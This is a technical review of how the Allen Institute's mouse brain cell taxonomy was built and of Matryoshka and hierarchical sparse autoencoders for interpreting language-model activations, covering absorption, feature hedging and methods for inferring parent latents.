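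Where both kits sampled a type well, its boundary therefore has to appear in both datasets, which makes it less likely to be an artefact of one kit. This check isn't possible for cerebellar types. If a cluster had fewer than 4 cells from the newer kit or fewer than 10 from the older one, the software left that kit out of the comparison and used only the other.

The joint clustering gave 5,283 clusters. The researchers then checked these by hand and removed more noisy ones, which left 5,200 clusters and 4,041,289 cells. They removed clusters that had odd quality scores, showed odd expression of well-known marker genes, or were absent from a map of the brain made with MERFISH. This microscopy method counts the RNA of selected genes in thin slices of tissue, so it records where each cell lies. The map covered 500 genes in about 4.3 million cells from one male mouse.

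### A looser rule for some cells

The same map showed that some clusters were too coarse. Astrocytes and the related cells that line the brain's fluid-filled cavities vary gradually across the brain, and the clusters missed much of this variation. A few clusters of hindbrain neurons also contained clearly dissimilar cells. The researchers re-clustered both sets of cells with the threshold lowered from 150 to 80. Four genes at the cap add up to 80, so this roughly halves the number of genes needed. The new clusters were more distinct in both location and markers.

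Re-clustering the same cells added a net 91 clusters. The total of 5,322 therefore mixes levels of granularity, since two groups of astrocytes can count as separate types on evidence that would leave two groups of cortical neurons merged. The exception was made because hindbrain neurons are hard to collect and those that survive leak more RNA, so a real difference is harder to detect there than in the cortex. But experts decided where to make exceptions by looking at location, so for these clusters, too, a match with location is not independent evidence.

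Finally, the researchers filled gaps in the map where no sequenced cells matched the tissue. They added 31 clusters made mostly from cell nuclei, which survive preparation better than whole neurons. They had clustered the nuclei at a threshold of 130, and they added only 1,687 of them because that dataset's lower sensitivity could have blurred distinctions they had already made.

### Grouping the clusters

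To build the upper levels, Yao and colleagues grouped whole clusters. They had already compared every pair of clusters, about 13.5 million pairs, and pooled the 20 best markers in each direction from each comparison, which gave 8,460 genes. Of these, 534 code for transcription factors. They averaged the expression of those 534 genes over the cells in each cluster, linked each cluster to its five nearest neighbours, and ran Leiden on the resulting graph at resolutions of 0.1, 0.2, 1, 5 and 8. A resolution of 0.2 gave 48 groups, the first version of the classes, and a resolution of 8 gave 240, the first version of the subclasses. They report no score that favoured these two resolutions over the other three.

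Averaging gives every cluster equal weight, whether it has a few dozen cells or many thousands. The upper levels therefore depend on how finely the lowest level is divided. If the first stage splits a population into ten very similar clusters, the five nearest neighbours of each will probably all be among the other nine, and the population will have few links to anything else. It can then form its own group more easily than if the first stage had split it into only two clusters.

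The researchers viewed the computed groups on the MERFISH slices and on UMAPs, flat maps that place cells with similar expression near one another. They reassigned borderline clusters and split or merged groups until they had 338 subclasses. A similar review reduced the 48 classes to 34. Yao and colleagues describe the final adjustments as affecting a small fraction of the clusters, but there are 41% more subclasses and 29% fewer classes than the algorithm returned. If the description covers the whole revision, most of the extra subclasses must be small.

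Groups from separate runs at 0.2 and 8 don't necessarily nest, so the researchers had to keep each subclass whole when they assigned clusters to classes.

The researchers made the supertypes last, by running the same algorithm separately on the clusters in each subclass, so no supertype can span two subclasses. Instead of relying on transcription factors, they used the 20 genes that best distinguished each pair of clusters in that subclass, whatever the genes' function. The genes that define supertypes therefore differ between subclasses, and the researchers adjusted the results by hand to make them more consistent.

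So the procedure guarantees nesting at every level for any set of cells. The table separates what the software computed from what people decided.

| Step | Computed from the data | Set as a threshold | Settled by experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality control | Quality and doublet scores | Cut-offs for each kind of cell | – |
| Clustering | Splits and marker genes | Score of 150 | – |
| Removing noise | Candidate clusters | Limits on RNA counts and quality | Borderline cases; a later check by hand |
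| Re-clustering | New splits | Score of 80 | Which cells to re-cluster |
| Adding nuclei | Clusters of nuclei | Score of 130 | Which clusters to add |
| Subclasses | 240 groups | Resolution of 8, five neighbours | Changes leading to 338 |
| Classes | 48 groups | Resolution of 0.2, five neighbours | Changes leading to 34; whole subclasses kept together |
| Supertypes | Groups within each subclass | 20 genes for each pair of clusters | Adjustments for consistency |

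The clusters are the most automatic level, and in most of the brain they are based on one explicit rule. All the levels above them involved human judgment.

The final taxonomy has 34 classes, 338 subclasses, 1,201 supertypes and 5,322 clusters. (An earlier version, which an Allen Institute tutorial still uses, had 32, 306, 1,045 and 5,200.) A class has about ten subclasses on average, but the number varies widely. The class of midbrain neurons that release glutamate, the brain's main excitatory transmitter, has 37 subclasses, while the class of midbrain dopamine neurons has only one, which contains 43 clusters. Moving from class to subclass therefore adds no detail for these dopamine neurons, so a level does not represent a fixed amount of difference between cells.

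The Allen Institute has since combined its cells with the Broad Institute's separate collection of mouse brain nuclei. *Consensus Whole Mouse Brain #1* describes the resulting taxonomy of 7,651,713 cells and nuclei, which has 43 classes, 414 subclasses, 1,386 supertypes and 6,721 clusters. The researchers used the same iterative clustering strategy as before but found 26% more clusters. The larger sample may account for some of the increase, although they also changed how they combined datasets.

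### One cluster at four levels

The tutorial on the released files includes a cluster called 0326 L2 IT PPP-APr Glut_3. "L2" stands for layer 2 of the cortex, and "IT" stands for intratelencephalic, meaning that the cells' output fibres stay within the front part of the brain. "PPP-APr" is the region where most of the cells lie, and "Glut" means that they release glutamate.

Cluster 0326 belongs to supertype 0082, along with cluster 0327. Under the general rule, at least eight on–off markers separate the two clusters. Clusters 0322, 0323 and 0325 belong to a different supertype, 0081. Both supertypes are in subclass 018, L2 IT PPP-APr Glut, whose clusters were grouped into supertypes using the genes that vary most among its neurons. The subclass itself began as a grouping based on transcription factors, and it belongs to class 01, IT-ET Glut.

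0326 shares a class with neurons whose fibres leave the front of the brain ("ET", for extratelencephalic). The other main class of excitatory cortical neurons, NP-CT-L6b Glut, consists mostly of cells in the deep layers. So the broadest division here does not simply follow where the fibres go.

The names reflect how the researchers built the levels. They named each subclass for its region and transmitter, sometimes adding a marker gene. A supertype's name is its subclass's name plus a number, and a cluster's name is its supertype's name with another number in front. The name of cluster 0326 therefore contains no biological information beyond its subclass.

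### Why transcription factors

Yao and colleagues preferred transcription factors to the full set of markers because using them gave better agreement with known lineage and location. They give no score for this agreement, but they did measure two other things.

The expression profiles of different clusters were less correlated when Yao and colleagues used only transcription factors than when they used all the markers, genes for adhesion molecules, or "functional" genes such as those for ion channels and neuropeptides. They conclude that transcription factors distinguish cell types best. But low correlation is weak evidence for this, because random noise in the measurements would also lower it.

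A classification test is more convincing. The researchers held back a fifth of the cells at a time and assigned each one to the cluster whose average expression it most resembled. With all 8,460 genes, the median subclass accuracy was 0.98. It was 0.94 with the 534 transcription factors, 0.90 with 541 functional genes, 0.81 with 534 adhesion genes and 0.75 with 534 random markers. Part of the transcription factors' lead is built in, because the subclasses started out as groups based on them. The clusters are a fairer test because they were based on whichever genes varied most. At the cluster level, transcription factors still did better than the same number of random markers, though worse than the full set of genes.

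But genes that identify every cluster may still be a poor guide to which clusters belong together, so the case for grouping on transcription factors rests mostly on biology. In the embryo, these proteins mark out the regions of the brain and establish what each cell will become, and many of their genes stay active in the adult. Hox genes, for example, help set positions along the head-to-tail axis during development, and in the adult mouse they mark the neurons of the medulla, at the lower end of the brain. If the adult expression of transcription factors still reflects development, groups based on it should tend to follow the cells' developmental origins.

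The preference for transcription factors is partly a decision about what the taxonomy is for, and grouping neurons by present function would give a different result. The serotonin class contains 20 clusters that release serotonin and 12 that release only glutamate. A pharmacologist grouping neurons by what they release might put those 12 with other glutamate neurons. The taxonomy keeps them with the serotonin neurons because their overall expression is closely related, and Yao and colleagues suggest that such mixed groups may share a developmental origin.

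Choosing between two sets of genes gave the researchers limited room to select the answer they expected. Revising the groups by hand gave them far more, because it could move any border. The groups also do not always follow location. The neurons of the cerebellar nuclei lie deep in the cerebellum, but the taxonomy puts them in the classes of the medulla because they resemble medulla neurons more than they resemble those of the surrounding cerebellar cortex.

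Lineage is harder to judge because Yao and colleagues did not trace any cell's ancestry themselves, and for several classes of inhibitory neuron they call the link to a developmental origin only likely or potential. They expect that the scheme may need revision, most likely because of developmental data.

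## How Matryoshka sparse autoencoders train coarse and fine latents together

A Matryoshka sparse autoencoder has the same encoder and decoder as an ordinary one but a different loss. The loss trains the whole dictionary to reconstruct the network's activations, and also trains a series of prefixes of the dictionary, each containing the previous one, to do the same on their own. All the levels are learned in one training run and influence one another, whereas the Allen Institute's researchers assembled their coarser groups from finished clusters.

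### From embeddings to dictionaries

The method began as a way to save computing time. An embedding is a list of numbers that represents an image or a piece of text, and a search engine finds similar items by comparing their embeddings. Longer embeddings hold more detail but take more memory and time to compare. In *Matryoshka Representation Learning*, Kusupati, Bhatt and colleagues (2022) wanted a single embedding that users could shorten as needed. They trained an image network to produce 2,048 numbers and classify each image from the first 8 numbers, from the first 16, from the first 32, and so on up to the full list. The loss was the sum of the nine classification errors.

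The short versions were at least as accurate as networks trained separately at those lengths. A classifier that used more numbers only for harder images needed about 37 on average to match the accuracy of a separate embedding of 512. Kusupati and colleagues acknowledge nested dropout, which Oren Rippel and others had used to order the units of an autoencoder, as a forerunner. Nested dropout optimises for every possible cut-off, whereas the Matryoshka loss needs only a handful.

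The early numbers in a Matryoshka embedding seem to encode coarse distinctions more than fine ones. *Peeling the Matryoshka* (2026) notes that the 2022 paper had found a match with a two-level grouping of image labels, and reports a similar match for embeddings trained only for search. In those embeddings, longer prefixes correspond to deeper levels of a concept taxonomy. The study used shuffled and reversed orderings as controls. A loss that rewards making the early numbers useful can therefore put coarse distinctions first without any labels for the levels.

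### A sum of reconstruction errors

Bussmann and colleagues applied the idea to the latents of a sparse autoencoder. Their loss is

$$\mathcal{L}(x)=\sum_{m\in\mathcal{M}}\lVert x-\hat{x}_m\rVert_2^2+\alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{aux}},\qquad \hat{x}_m=b^{\text{dec}}+\sum_{i=1}^{m}f_i(x)\,d_i.$$

Here $\mathcal{M}$ is the set of prefix sizes, the largest of which is the size of the whole dictionary, $f_i(x)$ is the activation of latent $i$, and $d_i$ is its decoder direction. The auxiliary term $\mathcal{L}_{\text{aux}}$ keeps latents from becoming permanently inactive. Designs that use a sparsity penalty add one for each prefix.

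The encoder computes the activations once, and every reconstruction uses the same values, so a latent can't be active in the reconstruction from a short prefix and inactive in the one from the whole dictionary. Latents near the front contribute to every error in the sum, while the last ones contribute only to the error of the full dictionary, so they can specialise.

For their main experiments, Bussmann and colleagues controlled sparsity with BatchTopK instead of a penalty. For a batch of $B$ inputs, BatchTopK keeps the $B\times K$ largest activations and sets the rest to zero, so the L0 averages $K$ but can vary between inputs. They applied it to the whole dictionary before taking the prefixes, so no prefix has a fixed number of active latents. In a dictionary of 36,864 latents with an average L0 of 32, about 22 of the 32 active latents were among the first 2,304.

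After training, a fixed threshold replaces the comparison across the batch. Early latents then activate independently of later ones, so a researcher can use a prefix alone as a smaller dictionary. But these prefixes explain less of the variance than ordinary dictionaries of the same size and sparsity, whereas the shortened embeddings of Kusupati and colleagues were as accurate as embeddings trained separately at the same length.

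The prefix sizes can be fixed before training or drawn at random for each batch. Bussmann and colleagues mostly used fixed sizes with Gemma because these gave slightly better scores.

### What it costs a parent to fall silent

The comma example, in which one latent can stand for both "punctuation mark" and "comma", shows the effect on absorption. Let $p$ and $c$ be perpendicular unit vectors for a parent feature and a child feature, and suppose the child never occurs without the parent. Every relevant input is then either $p$ or $p+c$. A dictionary of two latents can represent $p+c$ in two ways.

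| On the input $p+c$ | Parent stays active | Parent falls silent |
|---|---|---|
| Directions of the two latents | $p$ and $c$ | $p$ and $(p+c)/\sqrt{2}$ |
| Total activation | 2 | $\sqrt{2}\approx 1.41$ |
| Error of the whole dictionary | 0 | 0 |
| Error of a prefix with only the parent | 1 | 2 |

As before, an ordinary loss favours the silent parent, because both solutions reconstruct the input perfectly and silence lowers the total activation. (Under BatchTopK there is no penalty, but silence frees a place among the active latents for something else.)

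The Matryoshka loss adds the prefix's reconstruction error. If the parent is active, the prefix reconstructs $p$ but not $c$, for a squared error of 1. If the parent is inactive, the prefix reconstructs neither, and the squared error is $\lVert p+c\rVert^2=2$.

Absorption can still lower the total loss if the sparsity penalty is strong enough. With a coefficient $\lambda$ on the total activation in both losses, absorption reduces the penalty by $\lambda(2-\sqrt{2})$ in the whole dictionary and by a further $\lambda$ in the prefix, or about $1.59\lambda$ altogether. If the activations stay at the values in the table, this reduction exceeds the extra error of 1 only when $\lambda$ is above about 0.63. In the ordinary loss, the threshold is zero.

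This protection depends on a prefix ending between the parent and the child. If none does, every loss that includes one latent also includes the other, and training favours absorption as much as it would without nested prefixes. The largest dictionary that Bussmann and colleagues trained has 65,536 latents, with prefixes of 2,048, 6,144, 14,336, 30,720 and 65,536. More than half of its latents, 34,816, lie beyond the fourth prefix, and nothing in the loss prevents them from absorbing one another. Random prefixes can separate any pair, but they rarely separate latents that are close together in the ordering.

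The parent also has to come first, but the loss doesn't guarantee this. Suppose the parent has length 1 and occurs in 30% of inputs, and the child has length 3 and occurs in a third of those inputs. A latent for the parent removes an average squared error of 0.3, while a latent for the combination removes $0.1\times(1^2+3^2)=1.0$. If the prefix has room for only one of them, the loss is lower with the combination, even though it is more specific.

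### Nesting sparsity levels instead

Two different methods are called Matryoshka sparse autoencoders. Zaigrajew, Baniecki and Biecek (2025), in *Interpreting CLIP with Hierarchical Sparse Autoencoders*, developed theirs independently of Bussmann and colleagues at about the same time. Their method varies the number of latents that may be active and leaves the dictionary whole. For each image, it reconstructs the activations from a small number of the most active latents, then from twice as many, and so on in powers of two, and adds up the errors. One version weights all the errors equally, and another gives more weight to the sparsest reconstructions.

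The sets of active latents for each image are nested, since the top four include the top two. But the latents have no fixed order across images. A latent for "police" could be the strongest on one photograph and the twentieth on another, so it is neither coarse nor fine.

This loss also affects absorption differently. If only one latent can be active on the input $p+c$, separate latents for $p$ and $c$ leave an error of 1, while a latent for the combination leaves none. In this example, nested sparsity levels therefore favour the combined latent, which nested dictionaries penalise.

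Zaigrajew and colleagues achieved a better trade-off between sparsity and accuracy. On ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, their version with extra weight on sparse reconstructions explained 99.3% of the variance with about 17% of its 6,144 latents active. An ordinary dictionary with a penalty on total activation explained 99.6%, but with 35% active. Both are far denser than dictionaries for language models, which typically have a few dozen latents active on each input.

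Zaigrajew and colleagues checked for a hierarchy by rebuilding each image's activations from its strongest latents, adding more in order of strength. With dictionaries trained with a small fixed number of active latents, the reconstructions stopped improving soon after that number was reached, whereas with theirs they kept improving. This is good evidence that the latents are ordered by importance on each image, but not that they are ordered from categories to subtypes, because the latent for an unrelated background detail would also be added late.

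In the rest of the section, "Matryoshka" refers to nested dictionaries.

### A toy tree, children's stories and Gemma

Bussmann and colleagues first tested the loss on synthetic data whose true features were known. They arranged 20 features in a tree, gave each its own direction, and let a child occur only when its parent did. They trained an ordinary sparse autoencoder and a Matryoshka one, each with 20 latents, on this data for 40,000 steps. In the ordinary autoencoder, the latents for parent features did not activate when their children occurred. In the Matryoshka autoencoder, they stayed active, and almost every latent matched the direction of one true feature, although small overlaps between parents and children remained.

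The conditions were favorable, since there were exactly as many latents as features and the researchers steered the sparsity of the Matryoshka version towards the true average of 1.23 active features. The experiment shows that the loss can recover a tree that exists in the data, but it doesn't show what would happen with data that have no tree.

The small model trained on children's stories is a more realistic case. In an ordinary dictionary of 1,000 latents for this model, the latent for female words no longer responded to "Lily". A Matryoshka dictionary of 25,000 latents had specific latents for "Lily" and "Sue" and also kept a general latent that responded to both names.

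The researchers picked this example by hand, using an online tool that links latents across ordinary dictionaries of increasing size and displays them as trees. A fine latent can match several coarse ones, so the links often form a directed acyclic graph rather than a tree. The tool keeps only the best match, which makes the displayed trees tidier than the actual relationships.

In the main test, Bussmann and colleagues trained Matryoshka dictionaries of 65,536 latents on activations from the twelfth layer of Gemma 2 2B, a model with about two billion parameters. They trained on 500 million tokens of text and compared the Matryoshka dictionaries with six other designs, including ordinary BatchTopK dictionaries.

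The absorption test used the first letters of words. A simple classifier was trained directly on Gemma's activations to detect whether a word starts with a given letter. The test then identified the latents that track the same letter and counted the cases where the classifier was right but those latents didn't activate and a latent for the particular word did. At an L0 of 40, the absorption rate was 0.05 for the Matryoshka dictionary and 0.49 for the ordinary one. The Matryoshka dictionary also needed an average of one latent per letter, compared with three for the ordinary one.

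Spelling is a convenient test because there is no dispute about which letter a word starts with. It is also a narrow one, since the categories don't overlap and have only two levels, letter and word. Other measures point the same way, though less dramatically:

- A second autoencoder, trained on the decoder directions as in the Einstein example, explained 42% of their variance in a Matryoshka dictionary and 55% in an ordinary one. The Matryoshka latents therefore share less material.
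- In *targeted probe perturbation*, researchers remove the latents tied to one class and check that classifiers for other classes still work. In *spurious correlation removal*, they take a classifier that confuses two properties, such as profession and gender, and remove the latents for the unwanted one. The Matryoshka dictionaries did better than all six alternatives on both.
- GPT-4o mini wrote a description of each latent and then used it to predict where the latent would be active. The Matryoshka latents scored about the same as the ordinary BatchTopK ones.

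The results for dictionary size are the most relevant to granularity dependence. As the dictionaries grew from about 4,000 latents to 65,536, the Matryoshka version improved or held steady on almost every measure, while the other designs often got worse. A researcher who uses a larger Matryoshka dictionary to get more detail therefore loses fewer general latents than with the other designs.

However, the Matryoshka dictionary reconstructs activations slightly less accurately. At an L0 of 40, it explained 70% of the variance, compared with 72% for the ordinary one. Some loss is expected because a parent and child that are both active count as two active latents, while an absorbed pair counts as one. When the researchers fed the reconstructions back into Gemma, both kinds of dictionary worsened its predictions about equally at the higher L0 values, so the missing variance may have little effect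 on those predictions. Training took about 50% longer with five prefixes. Matryoshka dictionaries showed no clear advantage on models trained on chess and Othello.

### Hedging

The small overlaps in the toy tree have a systematic cause. A prefix that contains the parent but not the child makes an error whenever the child occurs, and tilting the parent's direction towards the child can reduce that error on average.

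Suppose the parent latent always has an activation of 1 and points along $p+tc$, where $t$ is the tilt. The child is present in a share $q$ of the parent's cases. When it is present, the prefix misses $(1-t)c$, and when it is absent, the prefix wrongly adds $tc$. The expected error is

$$E_{\text{prefix}}(t)=q(1-t)^2+(1-q)t^2,$$

which is smallest at $t=q$. If the child is present in 30% of cases, the best tilt for the prefix is 0.3 of the way towards $c$. The expected error falls from 0.30 to 0.21, but the parent latent no longer represents the parent alone.

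The loss of the whole dictionary pulls the other way. When the child is present, its own latent can supply the missing $(1-t)c$, so there is no error. When it is absent, the unwanted $tc$ remains. This adds another $(1-q)t^2$ to the sum, and the minimum moves to

$$t=\frac{q}{2-q}.$$

For $q=0.3$ this is about 0.18. The extra loss reduces the tilt but doesn't remove it.

With more than two prefixes, the tilt depends on which prefix first includes the child's latent. If $a$ prefixes contain the parent without the child and $b$ contain both, the same calculation gives $t=aq/[aq+(a+b)(1-q)]$. With five prefixes, the parent in the first, and $q=0.3$, the tilt is about 0.08 if the child enters in the second prefix and 0.26 if it enters in the fifth.

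The features $p$ and $c$ are perpendicular, but at a tilt of 0.18 their latents have a cosine similarity of about 0.17. Part of the resemblance between a coarse latent and a fine one can therefore come from the loss, which matters when looking for parents by comparing decoder directions. With several children, each child's latent also acquires a small negative component along its siblings' features, which cancels what the parent latent wrongly adds along them.

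Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025) named this effect in *Feature Hedging* and studied it in a dictionary with a single latent. When they trained it on two independent features, the latent matched the more frequent one cleanly. When the second feature was a child that occurred in 20% of the parent's cases, the latent's component along the child was about a quarter as large as its component along the parent. The formula for a prefix alone gives a ratio of 0.2. If the activation can rise when the child is present, as it could in their experiment, the same kind of calculation gives about 0.24.

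A stronger sparsity penalty doesn't help in the hierarchical case, because the tilted latent is active on exactly the same inputs as a clean one. Hedging can also occur without a hierarchy. Two features that tend to occur together get mixed, although a strong enough penalty can prevent this if the correlation is weak. If two features tend not to occur together, the latent for one acquires a negative component of the other. In both cases, adding a second latent solved the problem completely. Hedging is thus caused by having too few latents, as a short prefix does by design.

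Absorption therefore increases as the dictionary gets larger, while hedging, which comes from the reconstruction error, increases as the dictionary gets smaller.

To find out how common hedging is in language models, Chanin and colleagues took trained dictionaries, added 64 new latents to each and continued training. They also continued training the original dictionaries on the same text without the new latents. If an old latent had represented part of a feature that now has its own latent, the old latent's direction should move away from the new latent's direction. They measured the old latents' average movement along the new latents' directions, minus their movement along 64 random directions.

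In one case, a single added latent came to respond to stylesheet code in web pages. The old latent that lost the most of the new latent's direction responded to "rel", an attribute used mainly for linking stylesheets.

On Gemma 2 2B, hedging was far greater in dictionaries of 4,096 latents or fewer than in larger ones, but it did not reach zero even at 65,536. The first prefix in the Gemma experiments of Bussmann and colleagues has only 2,048 latents. A prefix isn't exactly comparable to a separate dictionary of the same size, because the losses of the longer prefixes reduce its hedging. Still, hedging probably distorts the coarsest latents most, and those are the ones a researcher would most like to read as general concepts.

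### Balancing the prefixes

Normally, the early latents learn from the errors of the longer prefixes as well as their own. In an ablation, Bussmann and colleagues blocked this influence with a *stop-gradient*, so that each group of latents learned only from the error of its own prefix. Absorption improved at low L0, but the reconstructions preserved less of Gemma's performance. The dictionary also did worse at classifying text from single latents and at removing spurious correlations, and the researchers dropped the idea.

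Hedging is a likely reason for the mixed result, because blocking the later losses would raise the tilt in the example from 0.18 back to 0.3. Chanin and colleagues used a similar version in a toy model and found that the parent's encoder acquired components of its children.

They propose a compromise, which they call a balance Matryoshka autoencoder. It multiplies the loss of each prefix by its own weight $\beta_m$. In the two-latent example, giving the prefix a weight of $\beta$ and the whole dictionary a weight of 1 changes the best tilt to

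$$t=\frac{\beta q}{\beta+1-q}.$$

For $q=0.3$, reducing $\beta$ from 1 to 0.25 cuts the tilt from 0.18 to 0.08. Setting $\beta=0$ removes the tilt but also the protection against absorption.

The formula leaves out the sparsity pressure, which Chanin and colleagues use to offset hedging. Absorption gives the parent's encoder a negative component of the child, which switches the parent off. Hedging gives it a positive component, so the two can cancel at the right weight. In a toy model with one parent and three equally frequent children, a weight of 0.25 on the inner prefix left the dictionary almost perfect. Training started from the correct solution, so the experiment tests whether the loss preserves that solution, not whether training would find it.

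One weight can't work equally well for every child, because the parent tilts more towards children that occur more often. When Chanin and colleagues changed the three children's frequencies to 2%, 20% and 50% of the parent's cases, the best weight they could find, 0.17, still left the parent slightly tilted towards the most common child and slightly suppressed by the rarest. They suggest that a separate weight for each latent might work better.

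On Gemma 2 2B, the researchers used five prefixes, from 128 to 32,768 latents, and gave each prefix a fixed fraction of the next longer prefix's weight. They trained ten dictionaries at each setting. A fraction of about 0.75, which gives the shortest prefix a weight of 0.32, beat both ordinary and standard Matryoshka dictionaries on targeted probe perturbation, feature splitting and classification from a few latents, and absorption stayed low. But spurious correlation removal worked better at higher fractions. The researchers don't fully understand why, since it should measure much the same thing as targeted probe perturbation.

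The improvement adds another parameter for the analyst to set. Bussmann and colleagues had found that absorption worsened when they gave the short prefixes less weight, and they kept the weights equal. The best setting depends on whether the analyst is more concerned about coarse latents that have exceptions or coarse latents that mix in their children.

### Adoption since 2025

The largest use so far is Gemma Scope 2, a collection of interpretability tools that Google DeepMind (2025) released on December 19, 2025. It includes sparse autoencoders for every layer of the Gemma 3 language models, which range from 270 million to 27 billion parameters (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025, *Gemma Scope 2*). The dictionaries have between about 16,000 and a million latents. The team used a version of the Matryoshka loss because it had previously reduced absorption (Google DeepMind, *Announcing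 Gemma Scope 2*).

The ordering also reduced the work of training some tools in the collection, which cover several layers at once and take a lot of compute to train from scratch. McDougall and colleagues initialized these tools with prefixes of the single-layer dictionaries, assuming that the early latents were the ones to keep. Because the ordering ranks latents only within each layer, this at first selected nearly the same concept from layer after layer, so they added a step that skips latents too similar to ones already chosen.

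Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope* web page credits Matryoshka training with finding more useful concepts and resolving flaws, but the technical paper lists as an open problem whether Matryoshka autoencoders help resolve feature splitting. The more cautious description fits the evidence better, because the clearest results on splitting concern first letters in one much smaller model.

Bolik, Stöpler and Andrzejak (2026), in *Beyond a Bag of Features*, found a related weakness in the released dictionaries. They reasoned that a yellow shovel is still a shovel, so adding the adjective should add latents for "yellow" and keep those for "shovel". They built 200 sequences in which a noun gains up to five adjectives, and recorded which latents were active on the noun. Some of the noun's original latents became inactive as it gained adjectives. Absorption may not be the cause, since Gemma's own activations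 for the noun change with the words before it. Either way, a latent in a Matryoshka dictionary can become inactive when its label still applies.

Other groups have trained or reused Matryoshka dictionaries on a smaller scale. *Interpreting Brain Responses to Language with Sparse Features from Language Models* (2026) uses one that Chanin and colleagues had trained on Gemma 2 2B, with 32,000 latents in five nested sets. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026) describes one with 51,200 latents, trained on the Swiss multilingual language model Apertus and made smaller than its ordinary counterparts to save computation. *CFM* (2026) describes a Matryoshka dictionary for patches of photographs, with 8,192 latents, of which 12 are active on an average patch.

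*Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) calls these dictionaries strong candidates for large-scale work but proposes further training to remove redundant latents and make their meanings more stable. Some researchers still use separate dictionaries to provide several levels of granularity. *Qwen-Scope* (2026), a collection of dictionaries for seven of Alibaba's Qwen models, adds wider ones to capture finer features in the mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of the network for each token.

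## Sparse autoencoders that assign each latent a parent

Every cluster in the Allen taxonomy belongs to a named supertype, subclass and class, but a Matryoshka dictionary doesn't label its latents with parents. If its prefixes are fixed, it doesn't even rank the latents individually, because swapping two latents in the same block (the latents that one prefix adds to the previous one) leaves the loss unchanged. To learn which coarse latent a fine one falls under, a researcher has to infer the link after training or build parents into the autoencoder.

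### Inferring parents after training

The simplest measure is activation coverage, $N_{pc}/N_c$, where $N_c$ is the number of inputs that activate the child $c$ and $N_{pc}$ is the number that activate both $c$ and the candidate parent $p$.

*Masked cosine similarity* also accounts for how strongly the latents activate. It is the cosine similarity between two latents' activations over a set of tokens, leaving out the tokens on which one chosen latent is inactive. The original version does this with each latent in turn as the chosen one and keeps the larger result, so the score is the same in both directions and can't show which latent is the parent. Bussmann and colleagues made it directional by using only the tokens on which the child is active. They also multiplied it by the child's maximum activation divided by the parent's, hoping to give less weight to latents that are barely active,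 and accepted links that scored above 0.6.

Suppose a latent for commas has an activation of 2 on four tokens, and a latent for punctuation marks has an activation of 3 on three of those tokens and six others.

| Measure | Comma as child of punctuation | Punctuation as child of comma |
|---|---|---|
| Activation coverage | 3/4 = 0.75 | 3/9 = 0.33 |
| Cosine similarity on the child's tokens | 0.87 | 0.58 |
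| The same, scaled by maximum activations | 0.58 | 0.87 |
| Original version, without direction | 0.87 | 0.87 |

Here the scaling reverses the result, only because the comma latent has weaker activations. The correct link falls just below the threshold of 0.6, and the wrong one passes. Bussmann and colleagues' tool always took the parent from the smaller of two dictionaries, so it could have missed the correct link but could not have returned the wrong one.

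Cao, Nhat and colleagues (2026) compared four versions of the measure in *Tree SAE*. The version that used both activation strength and scaling performed worst. The best version replaced every activation with 1 or 0 and left out the scaling. Its cosine similarity on the child's tokens is $N_{pc}/\sqrt{N_{pc}N_c}$, the square root of the coverage, so it ranks candidate parents exactly as coverage does.

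### Why coverage is not enough

A latent can cover a child that has nothing to do with it. Cao and colleagues found a latent that was active on 20% of tokens and had no meaning they could identify. Its direction was close to the one along which the network's activations vary most. Yet most of the more specific latents had perfect coverage under it. Frequency alone can't explain this, since a latent active on a random fifth of tokens would cover only about a fifth of the tokens on which any child is active. The latent came from one of their own Tree SAEs, which guarantee perfect coverage for any child assigned to a parent, so the design may have contributed.

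Another latent was active mainly on words about time, such as "today" and "morning". Two of the latents it covered were more specific time latents, but a third was active on "Republican" and "Democrat". The time latent was also weakly active on those political words, and coverage counts a weak activation the same as a strong one. Cosine similarity doesn't solve the problem, because dividing all the parent's activations on the child's tokens by a hundred doesn't change the similarity. Cao and colleagues found a similar mismatch in a Matryoshka dictionary, where an unrelated latent had a coverage of about 0.98.

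They therefore added a *reconstruction condition*, which requires the parent and the child both to point towards the child's concept. The score is

$$S(p,c)=\min\left(d_c^{*}\cdot d_c,\; d_c^{*}\cdot d_p\right),$$

where $d_p$ and $d_c$ are the two decoder directions and $d_c^{*}$ is an estimate of the concept's true direction. To get this estimate, the researchers trained a linear classifier to separate the tokens on which the child is active from all others, and took its weights. In their main test, a pair passed if both decoder directions were among the five in the dictionary most similar to $d_c^{*}$. The political latent scored much lower than the two real children of the time latent. The latent active on 20% of tokens had a low similarity to all ten of the child concepts they tried.

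The reconstruction condition would also lead to mistakes without coverage. For the concept "Monday", a latent for numerical prefixes such as "Mon" and "Poly" ranked second in similarity and the time latent ranked third, so the prefix latent would be the better parent if direction were the only criterion.

The condition depends on what the classifier learns. In the earlier example, "comma" was the sum of two perpendicular features, $p$ for punctuation and $c$ for the comma itself. A classifier that uses only $c$ separates commas from everything else perfectly. If training produced that classifier, the punctuation latent would score zero despite being the correct parent. Real activations are rarely so clean, and Cao and colleagues found that pairs with higher coverage generally also did better on the reconstruction test. Still, failing the condition is weaker evidence against a link than meeting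 it is for one.

### A small autoencoder under each latent

*Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures* (Muchane, Richardson and colleagues, 2025) gives each general latent its own set of children, so there is no need to search for parents. The design builds on a finding by Kiho Park and others that language models represent a specific concept as a general one plus a refinement. For example, the direction for "corgi" is the direction for "dog" plus a direction that distinguishes corgis from other dogs. The refinements for one general concept occupy a small subspace of their own.

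Their design, the H-SAE, has an ordinary dictionary at the top level and attaches a small "expert" autoencoder to each of its latents. The reconstruction is

$$\hat{x}=\sum_{j\in K(x)}\left[z_j d_j+U_j\,\mathrm{SAE}_j(V_j x)\right].$$

Here $K(x)$ is the set of the 32 most active top-level latents, and $z_j$ and $d_j$ are the activation and direction of latent $j$. The matrix $V_j$ compresses the input to four or eight dimensions, the expert selects the best of its 16 or 64 sublatents, and $U_j$ maps the result back to full size. An expert runs only when its top-level latent is in $K(x)$, so a sublatent cannot be active without its parent.

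The loss adds the error of the full reconstruction to 0.1 times the error of the top level alone. This is close to a Matryoshka loss with two prefixes and a low weight on the shorter one. Without the second term, the top-level latents could end up only switching their experts on or off. A further penalty on duplication among top-level latents also kept nearly all of them in use.

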